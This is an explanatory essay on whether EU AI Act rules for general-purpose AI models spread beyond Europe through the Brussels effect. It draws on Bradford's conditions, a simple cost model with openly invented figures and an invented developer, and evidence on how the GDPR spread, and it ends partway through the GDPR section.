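# The Brussels effect and frontier AI: whether EU rules for general-purpose models become worldwide practice

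## What the Brussels effect is and which AI rules it might spread

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU without any treaty requiring it. Rules can spread when companies apply an EU standard to their business in other parts of the world, or when governments elsewhere pass laws modelled on the EU's. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012, after the city where the EU's main institutions sit. Scholars have since applied it to rules in many fields, including chemicals, food safety, mergers and privacy.

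The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Most frontier developers, meaning the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, have their headquarters outside the EU and sell across much of the world, so EU rules could in principle change how they treat users outside the EU. It is easy to misjudge whether the rules cause such changes, partly because people use "Brussels effect" to mean several different things, and partly because a company can have many reasons for doing what an EU rule requires.

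### Legal reach, company practice and copied law

People use the term Brussels effect "rather loosely", as Greenleaf puts it in *EU AI Act*, for any way that EU standards come to be followed abroad. It covers at least three things that need separate names.

EU law has *extraterritorial reach* when it binds a foreign firm because that firm sells into the EU. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, for example, covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A developer in San Francisco with customers in Paris has the same duties as a developer in Paris. This reach does not by itself spread the rules beyond the EU, because the San Francisco firm could follow the Act in Paris and ignore it in Chicago.

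The *de facto effect* occurs when a firm applies an EU standard to products or conduct outside the EU even though no local law requires it. For example, EU law required new phones sold in the EU to have a USB-C port by the end of 2024. Apple, which had used its own connector on iPhones, switched to USB-C with the iPhone 15 in 2023. It also made the switch in the United States, where no federal law required it.

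The *de jure effect* occurs when governments outside the EU adopt laws modelled on EU law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 as an example. The law gives Chinese citizens protections against private companies much like those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but none against the Chinese state.

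Greenleaf counts extraterritorial application as a Brussels effect in its own right, but Bradford does not. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of her original article, she argues that a jurisdiction's ability to regulate foreign sellers does not by itself make its standard global. The standard becomes global only when an exporter that has changed its product or conduct for the strict market decides to do the same worldwide. Bradford's definition is more useful for AI because, under Greenleaf's, the AI Act had a Brussels effect as soon as it bound its first American developer, even if that developer changed nothing outside the EU.

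The line between legal obligation and voluntary adoption can still be unclear. *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect* (Patrin, 2021), a review of Bradford's later book, points to work by the legal scholar Joanne Scott on "territorial extension", where EU legislation requires conduct in another country to accord with EU law. Some duties on AI models may work like this. Bradford's theory leaves it to a firm's commercial judgement whether to apply EU rules to customers elsewhere. But a firm typically trains a model once, before selling it anywhere, so a European condition on training can change what American customers receive without the firm making that choice.

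Greenleaf also includes a fourth category, EU standards that enter international agreements and technical standards. Bradford treats negotiated agreements separately, as political globalization, because governments have consented to a common rule, whereas the Brussels effect concerns how rules spread without that consent.

Siegmann and Anderljung reduce the de facto effect to a short decision tree. For the effect to occur, the EU rule must be stricter than rules elsewhere in at least some respect, the firm must stay in the EU market, and it must offer the compliant product outside the EU as well. The last condition depends on what Bradford calls divisibility, or how cheaply a firm can follow one standard in the EU and another elsewhere. Because the outcome can differ between requirements, Siegmann and Anderljung treat the spread of rules as a matter of degree.

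Researchers disagree about why other countries copy EU laws. In Bradford's account, company practice changes first, and exporters that have paid to meet the EU standard then lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors that have not. Siegmann and Anderljung list this as one of four channels. The others are that a government copies an EU law because it expects the law to serve its own goals, that the EU promotes its rules in international bodies and negotiations, and that the EU attaches conditions to trade. They add that researchers had demonstrated the lobbying channel for only one EU regulation, a voluntary environmental management scheme called EMAS. Greenleaf likewise holds that Bradford's market mechanism did not produce the many foreign copies of the GDPR. If they are right, a country could copy the AI Act even if no company had changed anything outside Europe, and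 a company could change its worldwide practice even if no other country copied the law, so evidence for one effect would not be evidence for the other.

### From California to Brussels

The idea behind the Brussels effect predates the term and began with American rules. In the early 1990s a common worry about free trade was the "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken their regulations to attract business. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that trade could also push standards upwards. His main example was California, which had led on car emission standards since the early 1970s. California was too large a market for carmakers to give up, and building one kind of car was cheaper than building two, so its strict standards raised standards elsewhere. Vogel called this the California effect.

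Stricter American rules once helped to tighten European ones. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) recounts how the European Community tightened its car emission standards in the 1980s. Germany pushed for the change mainly because of public alarm about acid rain. But German carmakers also exported heavily to the United States and were already building cars that could meet the stricter American limits. This strengthened their government's support, since tighter European rules would hurt their European rivals more than them.

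Persuasive stories like this are easy to collect selectively. When economists and political scientists looked for the California effect in larger datasets, the results were uneven. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, used figures on what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". Perkins and Neumayer found more support for the effect when they looked only at car emission standards in developing countries. Countries that exported cars and parts to places with stricter standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. The two findings are compatible, because a car standard can spread through trade in cars, while a state's overall spending on pollution control isn't tied to any product that crosses a border. Vogel's own follow-up project also had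 mixed results. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introductory essay to the resulting volume, reports continued divergence between countries alongside some movement towards stricter rules.

In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) applied the idea to the EU, arguing that the EU had a power over world markets that most observers had missed and that it could use without the cooperation of other governments. By her account, the United States had set the world's consumer and environmental standards until the 1980s, after which the EU became the stricter of the two. She added to Vogel's work a set of five conditions under which a single jurisdiction can set rules for everyone, of which market size is only the most obvious. She also shifted the emphasis from laws to business. Earlier work had mostly looked for governments that formally raised their standards, but Bradford thought this often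 failed to happen, and that American firms could run much of their global business under EU rules while American law stayed as it was. She denied that this was imperialism, because on her reading the EU writes rules for its own market and their influence abroad is largely a by-product.

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2020) extended the argument with case studies of competition law, the digital economy, consumer safety and the environment. Patrin found the book convincing but noted that it added little to the basic theory of 2012. That theory was therefore complete well before anyone wrote a law about large AI models, and it was based on goods and services such as chemicals, food and online platforms.

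### The rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers, the lower of which includes all of them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total used in training roughly measures the scale of the training. Providers in this tier must document their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. The Act exempts some free and open-source models from some of these requirements.

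The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could do significant damage across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for the lower tier. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need just under twelve days at full speed to do that many. The European Commission put the cost of such a training run in the tens of millions and said that only a handful of companies developed models of this kind. Their providers must notify the Commission and take steps to assess and limit the risks, even if they release the model as open source.

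The Act uses the threshold as a proxy for capability. The Commission can also designate models as systemic-risk models on other grounds. Article 51, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, for instance because better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computation. A foreign law that used 10^25 would therefore be copying a figure that the EU treats as provisional.

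The Act states these duties in general terms. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, "the code" for short, which independent experts drafted in a process that took in many interested parties. It is voluntary. A provider that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and a provider that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) the European Commission describes three chapters:

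- Transparency, which includes a standard Model Documentation Form and is meant for providers in both tiers;
- Copyright, also for both tiers;
- Safety and Security, which concerns only the providers of systemic-risk models.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the code's signatories, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to keep the code's application consistent. Signing is a way of obeying EU law in the EU, so it does not by itself show a Brussels effect. That depends on what signatories do for models and customers the Act does not cover.

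The timetable has four dates:

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission publishes the code.
- 2 August 2025: the duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin.

For a full year, developers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. Anyone who judges the Act by that year should allow for the lack of an immediate threat of penalties under these rules. The best-known forecast about the rules was also made before they existed. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of the AI Act would probably have both a de facto and a de jure effect, but they were working from the Commission's draft of April 2021, which centred on "high-risk" uses such as hiring software and medical devices. They guessed that general-purpose models might see a de facto effect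 too, because developers would want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default.

### Four tests of whether a practice is owed to Europe

Siegmann and Anderljung note in a footnote that when another jurisdiction adopts a rule similar to the EU's, it is hard to tell whether the EU caused this or whether both responded to the same regulatory need. The same difficulty arises when a developer outside the EU does something that the AI Act requires. Four questions help distinguish EU influence from other causes.

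1. *Did it come after the rule?* A practice that was in place before anyone in Brussels proposed the rule can't be its result. The relevant date is when people could see the rule coming, which may be years before it applies. Patrin used to work as a consultant who briefed Japanese manufacturers on new EU legislation, and her clients used the information to adapt their future production. For AI this means that a change in 2024 could still be a response to duties that began in August 2025. Coming later proves very little by itself, though, since a great deal happened in AI after 2021.

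2. *Does it match the rule's distinctive content?* A promise to "assess serious risks" could come from anywhere. A foreign statute that sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, or a company that hands the Commission's documentation form to customers in Brazil, has adopted something more particular. But a match can also run the other way. The European Commission describes the safety chapter of the code as a set of "state-of-the-art practices". If the drafters took a practice from the industry, then finding it in the industry is no sign of European influence, however exact the match.

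3. *Do those who adopted it name the rule as a reason?* A company that writes "we are extending this to all users because of the AI Act" has given useful evidence. Silence is weaker evidence on the other side. In Bradford's account firms usually adopt EU standards reluctantly, and reluctant adopters have little cause to advertise. Companies also choose their reasons for the audience, and the explanation they offer to a European regulator may not be the one they offer at home.

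4. *Would they have done it anyway?* This is the question that the other three are trying to get at, and nobody can observe the answer directly. Comparison is the usual substitute. Bradford reports one about cars. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals had almost no impact on American manufacturers, which sold virtually no cars in the EU, but it did influence Japanese and Korean ones, which sold many. If all of them had changed in the same way, the directive would have been a poor explanation. The AI equivalent is to look at developers with little or no European business, or at what a developer did before the rule. It also matters whether some other law requires the same thing. A firm that follows a Californian statute in California is obeying California, even if the EU has a similar rule.

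Failing the first test nearly rules out a Brussels effect, but passing it is only weak evidence for one. Distinctive content is usually the most informative evidence available, provided that the content originated in Brussels. There are too few frontier developers for the kind of statistical study that Perkins and Neumayer could do for cars, so judgements about AI will mostly have to rest on case studies, which Perkins and Neumayer regarded as suggestive, not conclusive.

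An invented case shows how a practice can match a rule that did not cause it. Larkfield, a developer in Vancouver, publishes a safety framework in October 2025, a written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It promises to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. The framework closely resembles the code's safety chapter and came out after it. But Larkfield has no customers in Europe. It began drafting in 2023 because its insurer refused to cover it without a written policy, and it took all three promises from the insurer's template, which followed what other developers were already doing. The code's drafters had looked at those developers too. Larkfield would have published the same document in the same month without the AI Act.

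Suppose Larkfield now enters the European market in 2027 and fills in the Commission's Model Documentation Form for its new customers. Because maintaining two sets of paperwork is a nuisance, it starts giving the European form to its Canadian customers too, and tells them why. The paperwork in Canada is now a de facto effect, but the safety framework still isn't, even though it looks just as European.

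## Why a firm may apply European rules worldwide

Larkfield gave the European form to its Canadian customers because keeping two sets of paperwork was a nuisance. The theory behind the de facto effect is largely about how big such a nuisance must be before a firm uses one version everywhere. A second form takes someone an afternoon, while a second large model could cost tens of millions to train. The firm has to weigh the saving from a single version against whatever it loses by giving customers in Toronto or Chicago a product designed around a law they don't live under.

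Bradford listed five conditions under which a firm may apply European rules worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung later reworked them into something closer to a company's own calculation, which is easier to apply to one AI rule at a time.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford presents five conditions as necessary for the Brussels effect: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, regulatory targets that cannot move away, and production or conduct that a firm cannot cheaply divide between markets.

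A foreign firm adjusts to a market's standard when access to that market is worth more to it than the cost of adjusting. The value of access depends on how many customers there are, how rich they are, and whether the firm could sell the same goods elsewhere. The cost includes the initial redesign and recurring expenses such as licences and approvals. Market size therefore matters relative to the firm's other sales, which is why a European directive on car parts could matter to Korean carmakers and hardly at all to American ones. But size can't be the whole explanation. When Bradford wrote, the EU's economy was worth about $17 trillion a year and the American one over $15 trillion, so on that measure the US could have set the world's standards almost as easily as the EU.

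Bradford uses "regulatory capacity" to mean institutions that can write rules competently and enforce them, as a last resort by shutting a firm out of the market. The United States has this too, but she thought few other jurisdictions did, and she expected the fast-growing Asian economies to need time to build it. The EU's capacity is greatest in areas such as trade and competition policy and smallest in foreign and security policy, where the member states have kept much of the power. Frontier AI straddles the two because the Commission regulates models as products in the single market, while national governments also treat the most capable ones as a security matter.

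Bradford argues that the EU differed from the United States in its willingness to use its regulatory capacity for strict rules. A strict rule displaces laxer ones because a product that meets it usually meets them as well. Other governments can do little about this. If the US government thinks a European rule is excessive, passing a milder one changes nothing for a firm that already follows the European rule everywhere, and a tougher one would only add to the restrictions. Bradford attributes the EU's preference for strict rules partly to the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone has quantified a risk. American agencies generally have to show first that a risk is unreasonable and that the benefits of acting exceed the costs.

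The EU isn't always the strictest regulator. Bradford's counterexample is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law on corporate governance. Two jurisdictions can also be strict about different things, and a firm that can't separate its markets may end up following a combination of rules stricter than either requires.

The condition about targets is that they cannot easily move out of a rule's reach. Capital is elastic, which in economics means that it responds strongly to a change. A company can incorporate in another country, a shipping line can sail under another flag, and traders could move some of their business to financial centres elsewhere if the EU taxed financial transactions. Consumers mostly stay where they are. Bradford thinks the EU's rules spread abroad because the EU has concentrated on consumer markets, where a business must either meet the standard or give up the customers.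 The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models fit this description, since they would still apply to a developer that moved its laboratory to Nevada unless it also stopped serving Europeans.

These four conditions produce obedience only within the EU. Non-divisibility, which carries the standard further, takes three forms.

- *Legal non-divisibility* means that the firm can't lawfully or meaningfully do something in one jurisdiction while a second forbids it. Two companies can't merge in America and remain separate in Europe. The Commission stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell in 2001, although the US Department of Justice had approved the deal.
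- *Technical non-divisibility* means that the production process won't allow a separation. A farmer who grows genetically modified maize next to conventional maize may be unable to keep pollen from one out of the other, and so can't guarantee a clean crop for one export market alone.
- *Economic non-divisibility* means that the firm could make two versions but finds one cheaper, usually because of economies of scale. A single version can also help it to keep a uniform brand.

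In software, technical non-divisibility is hard to distinguish from economic non-divisibility, because engineers can nearly always build a second version if someone will pay for it. For AI models, the useful question is usually how much that version would cost.

### Customers abroad and the cost of a second version

Siegmann and Anderljung kept Bradford's five headings but divided several of them into parts. Their most useful change is to ask how customers react when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse, whereas Bradford asks whether the target of a rule can leave the EU. They consider customers inside and outside the EU separately because their reactions affect different decisions. If Europeans buy much less of the compliant product, the European market shrinks and the firm has more reason to abandon it. If customers elsewhere dislike the compliant product, the firm has more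 reason to make another version for them.

Siegmann and Anderljung argue that demand is more responsive when buyers have good substitutes or can move their purchases to another country. Buyers may also prefer a compliant product, for instance because they take European approval as a sign that it is trustworthy. The firm then loses little by selling that product everywhere, and may even gain. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it unlikely that Europeans would start buying their AI abroad, but they expected that suppliers might take longer to release products in Europe.

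They also add a condition that Bradford's list leaves out. The industry needs companies that sell both in the EU and elsewhere, because these companies carry the standard across borders. It helps if there are only a few of them. A company that adopts a costly standard worldwide risks losing customers to rivals that don't, but a handful of large companies can more easily settle on the same policy, which leaves none of them at a disadvantage.

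Their central comparison assumes the firm has already decided to stay in the European market and covers only its business outside the EU. If the firm sells the EU-compliant version everywhere, it earns what customers outside the EU will pay for that version, minus the extra compliance cost for each unit or user. If it makes a separate version for them, it earns what they will pay for that one, minus the cost of meeting other countries' rules and the cost of running two products. The firm picks the more profitable option. The comparison leaves out the fixed cost of meeting the EU rule because the firm has to pay it in both cases.

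An expensive rule can therefore spread as easily as a cheap one if firms pay the expense only once. Suppose one rule requires a developer to spend €5 million testing a model before release, and another requires a human to review one in every thousand conversations. Once the developer has paid to test the model for Europe, letting Canadian customers use it costs nothing more. Human review would cost more with every Canadian who signed up. Estimates of a law's total cost usually combine one-time and recurring costs. For the draft AI Act's high-risk rules, the Commission's impact assessment estimated the total at 6 to 10 percent of what firms invest in developing such systems, and an earlier study for the Commission estimated up to 17 percent. Siegmann and Anderljung note that firms would pay a significant part of this only once.

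Good drafting lowers these costs, so regulatory capacity matters for writing rules as well as enforcing them. The Commission's 2021 draft required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which no large dataset is. Google, Microsoft and Facebook objected that the requirement was unnecessary in some cases and impossible in others, and in early 2022 the French presidency of the EU Council proposed that data meet it only to the best extent possible. If the original wording had survived, firms might have had to choose between breaking the law and leaving the EU market, and there would have been no standard for them to apply worldwide.

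The cost of a second version depends on how early in development it has to diverge from the first. Siegmann and Anderljung call it "early forking" when compliance requires changing a fundamental part of the system, so that the developer has to maintain two separate sets of technology. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine is a late fork, because the developer can add it to the finished product and switch it on only for European accounts. A rule that changed what a model may learn from during its initial training would cause an early fork. The developer would have to train a second model to avoid the rule outside Europe, and then test, secure and update both.

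Making a separate version of a product for the EU costs less for a firm that already makes different versions for different markets. Partly for this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung thought that EU rules were unlikely to change AI products in China. Most of the dominant Chinese technology companies did little business abroad, and the exceptions, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, tended to have separate products for foreign markets already.

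The comparison makes the simplifying assumption, which they acknowledge, that a product that satisfies EU law is legal everywhere else. If another country required something that the EU forbade, the firm would have to make two versions or give up one of the markets.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

When they applied this reasoning to the draft AI Act, they considered the systems it classed as high-risk. They were most confident of a de facto effect for AI in products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices, machinery and toys, because multinational companies make many of these and sell much the same versions in many countries. They thought an effect plausible for software that hires, dismisses or assigns tasks to workers, and possible for remote biometric identification and legal technology, particularly if buyers came to see the European requirements as a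 mark of quality. They mostly did not expect one for AI in policing, education, critical infrastructure or credit scoring, where governments and regional firms are the main buyers. A border agency, for example, has little reason to follow rules that bind border agencies in other countries.

Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were more likely to spread, because they tend to have low running costs, improve the product in customers' eyes, or affect its design early on. Outright prohibitions seemed unlikely to spread, since their purpose is to remove a product from the European market, which leaves no compliant version to sell elsewhere. They were less sure about the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, because extending it worldwide would be cheap but so would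 confining it to Europe.

Their prediction for foundation models (large general-purpose models) was "likely for some". The draft did not class these models as high-risk, so the pressure to comply would come mainly from customers who built high-risk products on them. Whether that pressure was strong enough would depend on how large the market for high-risk applications became, whether legislators extended the Act to general-purpose systems, and whether compliance required developers to create separate versions early in development, for example by changing pre-training.

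Legislators settled one of these questions by giving providers of general-purpose models their own duties, which apply whether or not anyone builds a high-risk product on the model. This also made the size of the high-risk market much less important. The question about early forking remained open, and the answer can differ between duties. The predictions are deduced from a theory, and Siegmann and Anderljung called their conclusions tentative.

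### The choice as arithmetic

A simplified version of the theory has four quantities. Suppose a firm called Larkfield sells a model in Canada and is deciding what to do about Europe.

- *E* is the profit it would make in the EU from a compliant version, before paying the fixed cost of compliance.
- *F* is that fixed cost.
- *D* is the cost of keeping two versions.
- *L* is the profit it would lose by selling the compliant version outside the EU, through lower sales or higher running costs.

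Profit from selling the ordinary version outside Europe serves as the baseline, so each option counts only for what it adds to that or takes away:

- leaving the EU yields 0;
- splitting, with one version for the EU and another for everywhere else, yields *E* − *F* − *D*;
- one standard worldwide yields *E* − *F* − *L*.

One standard beats splitting when *L* is less than *D*, since the two expressions are otherwise the same. It beats leaving when *E* − *F* − *L* is more than 0. The firm therefore chooses one standard when *L* is less than both *D* and *E* − *F*. The cases below use invented figures in millions of euros over the life of the product, with *E* at 10 and *F* at 2 throughout.

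| *D* | *L* | Leave | Split | One standard | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 | One standard |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Split |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Leave |

Only the firm in the top row produces a de facto effect. The firm in the middle row complies just as fully in Europe, but its customers elsewhere notice no change. Something similar has happened with soy. *Supply chain divergence challenges a 'Brussels effect'* (Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor, 2024) describes separate flows of more and less sustainable beans.

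Legal non-divisibility amounts to an infinite *D*. The firm can't split, but it can still leave, and the bottom row shows that a high *D* alone doesn't make a rule spread. A rule can also spread when *D* is low. Larkfield's second set of paperwork would have cost very little, but giving Canadians the European form cost even less.

Europe's share of a firm's sales matters as well as its absolute size, because *L* grows with the number of customers outside Europe, while *D* is mostly the cost of building and maintaining a product and grows much more slowly. If the firm in the top row had four times as much business outside the EU, with the same loss per customer and the same value from Europe, *L* would rise from 1 to 4. That is more than *D*, so the firm would split.

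*L* can be negative if customers outside Europe prefer the compliant version. Suppose *L* is −1, so the firm gains 1 by selling that version in Canada. Without a European rule, it would not have spent 2 on compliance to gain 1. Once the rule has made it spend the 2, it collects the extra 1, and the change in Canada is a genuine de facto effect. If *L* were −3, the firm could have spent 2 to gain 3 without the rule, and the practice would probably have spread anyway. Foreign customers' preference for the compliant version can therefore make a rule more likely to spread, but also make it harder to show that the rule was responsible.

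Rules also interact, because a firm can put all the European rules into a single European version. Suppose a firm faces two rules that match the first two rows of the table. The cheap one has an *L* of 1 and would spread worldwide on its own. The costly one has an *L* of 6 and on its own would lead the firm to make a separate European version, at a cost of 3. Following both rules worldwide costs 7. Following the cheap rule worldwide and the costly one only in the European version costs 4. Putting both into the European version costs only 3, so the firm does this and the cheap rule no longer spreads. In the same way, a single unpopular requirement on AI models could keep several inoffensive ones from spreading, provided that they all apply to the same product and engineers can put them into the same version.

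Outsiders can rarely observe *D* or *L*, and the company itself may know them only roughly. So the formulas are more useful for identifying which facts would change a company's decision than for predicting the decision.

### Ignoring the rule

A firm can also sell its ordinary version in the EU and risk getting caught. If European customers value that version as much as the compliant one, this option is worth *E* minus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

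For the firm in the top row, the best lawful choice is worth 7, so it prefers to comply only if the expected penalty exceeds 3. This threshold is the sum of *F* and *L*, the firm's cost of complying under one standard. A fine of 20 with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement has an expected cost of 2, so a firm that cared only about profit would ignore the rule. If the chance of enforcement doubles, the expected cost rises to 4 and the firm complies everywhere.

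In the middle row, a firm starts complying in Europe only when the expected penalty exceeds 5, and it does not extend compliance elsewhere. In the bottom row, no penalty produces compliance, because the firm breaks the rule when the expected penalty is below 10 and leaves when it is above 10. Enforcement can therefore be necessary for a de facto effect without being enough to create one, because it makes breaking the rule less attractive but does not change the comparison between *D* and *L*. Siegmann and Anderljung make the first of these points, warning that without enforcement firms may not follow EU rules even inside the EU.

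### Leaving the European market

Bradford acknowledged that firms will give up the EU when adjustment is expensive and they have other places to sell, but she thought that few could afford to. In *The Icarus Effect in EU Law* (2026), Purnhagen and the agricultural economist Justus Wesseler take the possibility more seriously. When the EU demands more than access to its market is worth, companies and exporting countries may redirect their trade, withdraw, or move production out of the EU. This is the Icarus effect, named after the figure in Greek myth who flew too close to the sun on wax wings. They argue that the damage can be self-reinforcing, because each departure may reduce the EU's market power and, with it, the EU's influence.

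The bottom row of the table shows this case, but a firm can also leave Europe for other reasons. If the fixed cost *F* in the top row, where *D* is 3 and *L* is 1, rises from 2 to 9.5, one standard yields −0.5 and splitting yields −2.5, so the firm leaves. *F* does not affect whether the firm makes one version or two, but it can determine whether the firm makes a European version at all. Bradford lists strictness as a condition for the effect, but there is therefore a limit to how strict the rules can be before a firm leaves, and that limit is lower where Europe is a less important market.

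Purnhagen and Wesseler, who look mainly at environmental and supply-chain laws, expect results to differ by sector. The EU buys a limited and shrinking share of several commodities covered by its deforestation regulation, so it has less influence over their producers. Trade in chemicals is more closely integrated, so they think the EU's ecodesign rules have a better chance of changing production abroad. They recommend that the EU study the market before it legislates in the hope of a Brussels effect, write laws that regulators can adjust as they learn, and ask affected businesses whether they would bear the cost.

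It is uncertain how far the argument applies to AI models. A soy exporter that stops supplying Europe has the same beans to sell to another buyer, whereas a developer that stops serving Europeans frees up only computing capacity, so it has less to gain by leaving. The self-reinforcing part of the argument is also weaker in an industry with few sellers. When one developer withdraws, its European customers move to the remaining developers, which raises *E* for those developers. However, a firm can also make the calculation for each product and keep a single model or feature out of Europe, or release it there months later, while still selling everything else.

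### Whether all five conditions have to hold

Bradford's five conditions may not all be necessary for the effect. Sinopoli and Purnhagen (2016), in *Reversed Harmonization or Horizontalization of EU Standards*, applied them to three disputes over food at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Two concerned European restrictions, on genetically modified crops and on meat from cattle treated with hormones. The third concerned an American law against importing tuna from fleets whose methods killed dolphins. They found both a de facto and a de jure effect in every case, although the regulator often failed to meet all five conditions. In particular, the products were frequently divisible.

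Tuna is the clearest example. Crews can store dolphin-safe tuna apart from the rest on the same ship, and canneries can process the two separately, so a fleet could have sold dolphin-safe tuna in the United States and the rest elsewhere. Even so, Canada, South Korea and others stopped using the nets in question in the eastern tropical Pacific, and Spain, Senegal and New Zealand pressed their boats to follow American procedures for releasing dolphins.

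Sinopoli and Purnhagen acknowledge that three cases can't support much of a generalization. They also chose disputes that had reached the WTO, where the stakes are unusually high. Their definition of the effect is broader than Bradford's, covering any dominant regulator whose standards spread through law or economic power. In the tuna case, the United States was threatening import restrictions, and in 1992 it signed a dolphin protection agreement with Mexico and eight other countries. Bradford would probably class the threats as coercion and the agreement as negotiated harmonization, both of which she separates from the Brussels effect. The disagreement over whether her conditions are necessary therefore comes partly from different definitions of the effect.

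But the finding about divisibility is what the arithmetic predicts. A firm can follow one standard even for a product that is easy to divide, as long as dividing it costs more than the firm would lose by applying the standard everywhere. According to Sinopoli and Purnhagen, dolphin-safe methods had become more profitable, partly because American shoppers preferred dolphin-safe tuna. If so, *L* was close to zero or below it, and even a small *D* was enough to favor a single standard. The same could be true of an AI rule that costs developers almost nothing to follow everywhere, even if engineers could confine it to Europe in a day.

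## How far European privacy, product and platform rules spread

Earlier EU rules are a test of this reasoning, because firms have had time to choose between one worldwide standard and a separate one for Europe. These include the rules on personal data, chemicals, phone chargers and online platforms. Selling a separate version in Europe is easy under some of these rules and expensive under others, so some should have spread further than others.

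### What Microsoft and Facebook did about the GDPR

Four days before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Microsoft (2018) promised to extend the law's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft will extend GDPR rights to customers worldwide* (2018), customers could find out what data Microsoft collected about them, correct it, delete it or take it elsewhere. Microsoft had made the necessary changes to its online privacy dashboard in January, so by May it had already paid for most of the work, and letting customers outside the EU use the same dashboard cost little more.

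Microsoft's promise is good evidence of a de facto effect. The company named the GDPR as its reason, the timing fits, and the right to take one's data to another company was a distinctive part of the European law. Microsoft also said it had been calling for a national US privacy law since 2005, so it may have needed less persuading than most companies. But its promise covered the main consumer rights, which are only part of what the GDPR requires.

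Facebook's response is harder to classify. In April 2018 it announced that it would offer its new privacy controls to users worldwide. That same month it emerged that Facebook was also moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent company.

Facebook's change from Irish to American contracts mattered because the GDPR covers a company established in the EU even when the people whose data it handles live elsewhere. A Brazilian user with an Irish contract could have claimed European rights. Under an American contract she could use the same privacy settings, but Facebook was free to withdraw them, and she could no longer complain to the Irish regulator. The GDPR had also raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Facebook, with revenue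 of about $40 billion in 2017, the maximum was roughly $1.6 billion.

Facebook extended the settings beyond Europe, which cost little, but confined the legal liability to Europe. It had more to lose than Microsoft from binding limits on the use of personal data, since nearly all its revenue came from targeted advertising, while most of Microsoft's came from software and cloud services. Facebook is therefore an example of the Brussels effect only if the term includes settings that spread without the law behind them.

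### Websites outside the law's reach

Promises by two of the world's largest companies are weak evidence of what other companies do. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They counted how many outside domains each site contacted on 21 dates before the GDPR took effect and 12 afterwards. Most web pages load material from other companies' servers, such as an advertising script or an embedded video, and each request can pass on information about the visitor.

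They then sorted the sites by where their owners and audiences were. The GDPR applies if either is in the EU. About 62 percent of the sites had neither in the EU, so a change on those sites would go beyond what the law required. To estimate the immediate effect, the researchers compared each site with itself, allowed for different trends before and after 25 May 2018, and measured the jump at that date. They did the same for the outside domains that set cookies, the small files that let a company recognise a returning visitor.

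| Owner | Audience | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row shows the possible Brussels effect, which is clearly different from zero but small. Those sites had contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a fall of 2.2 percent is about a third of one domain per site. The fall was also temporary, and by mid-November the sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookie-setting domains had returned to its earlier level by October. Use of those domains then fell in all four groups around the time new versions of Safari and Firefox began to block tracking cookies.

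Peukert and colleagues are cautious about the cause because they had no comparison group that the GDPR could not have affected. They concluded that the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, which broke that March, did not fully explain the fall. They also point out that companies outside Europe were unsure whether the law covered them, since this can depend on things like a website's language and currency. Some may have removed trackers as a precaution. If so, part of the 2.2 percent reflects uncertainty about the GDPR's reach outside Europe rather than a decision to give non-Europeans a European standard.

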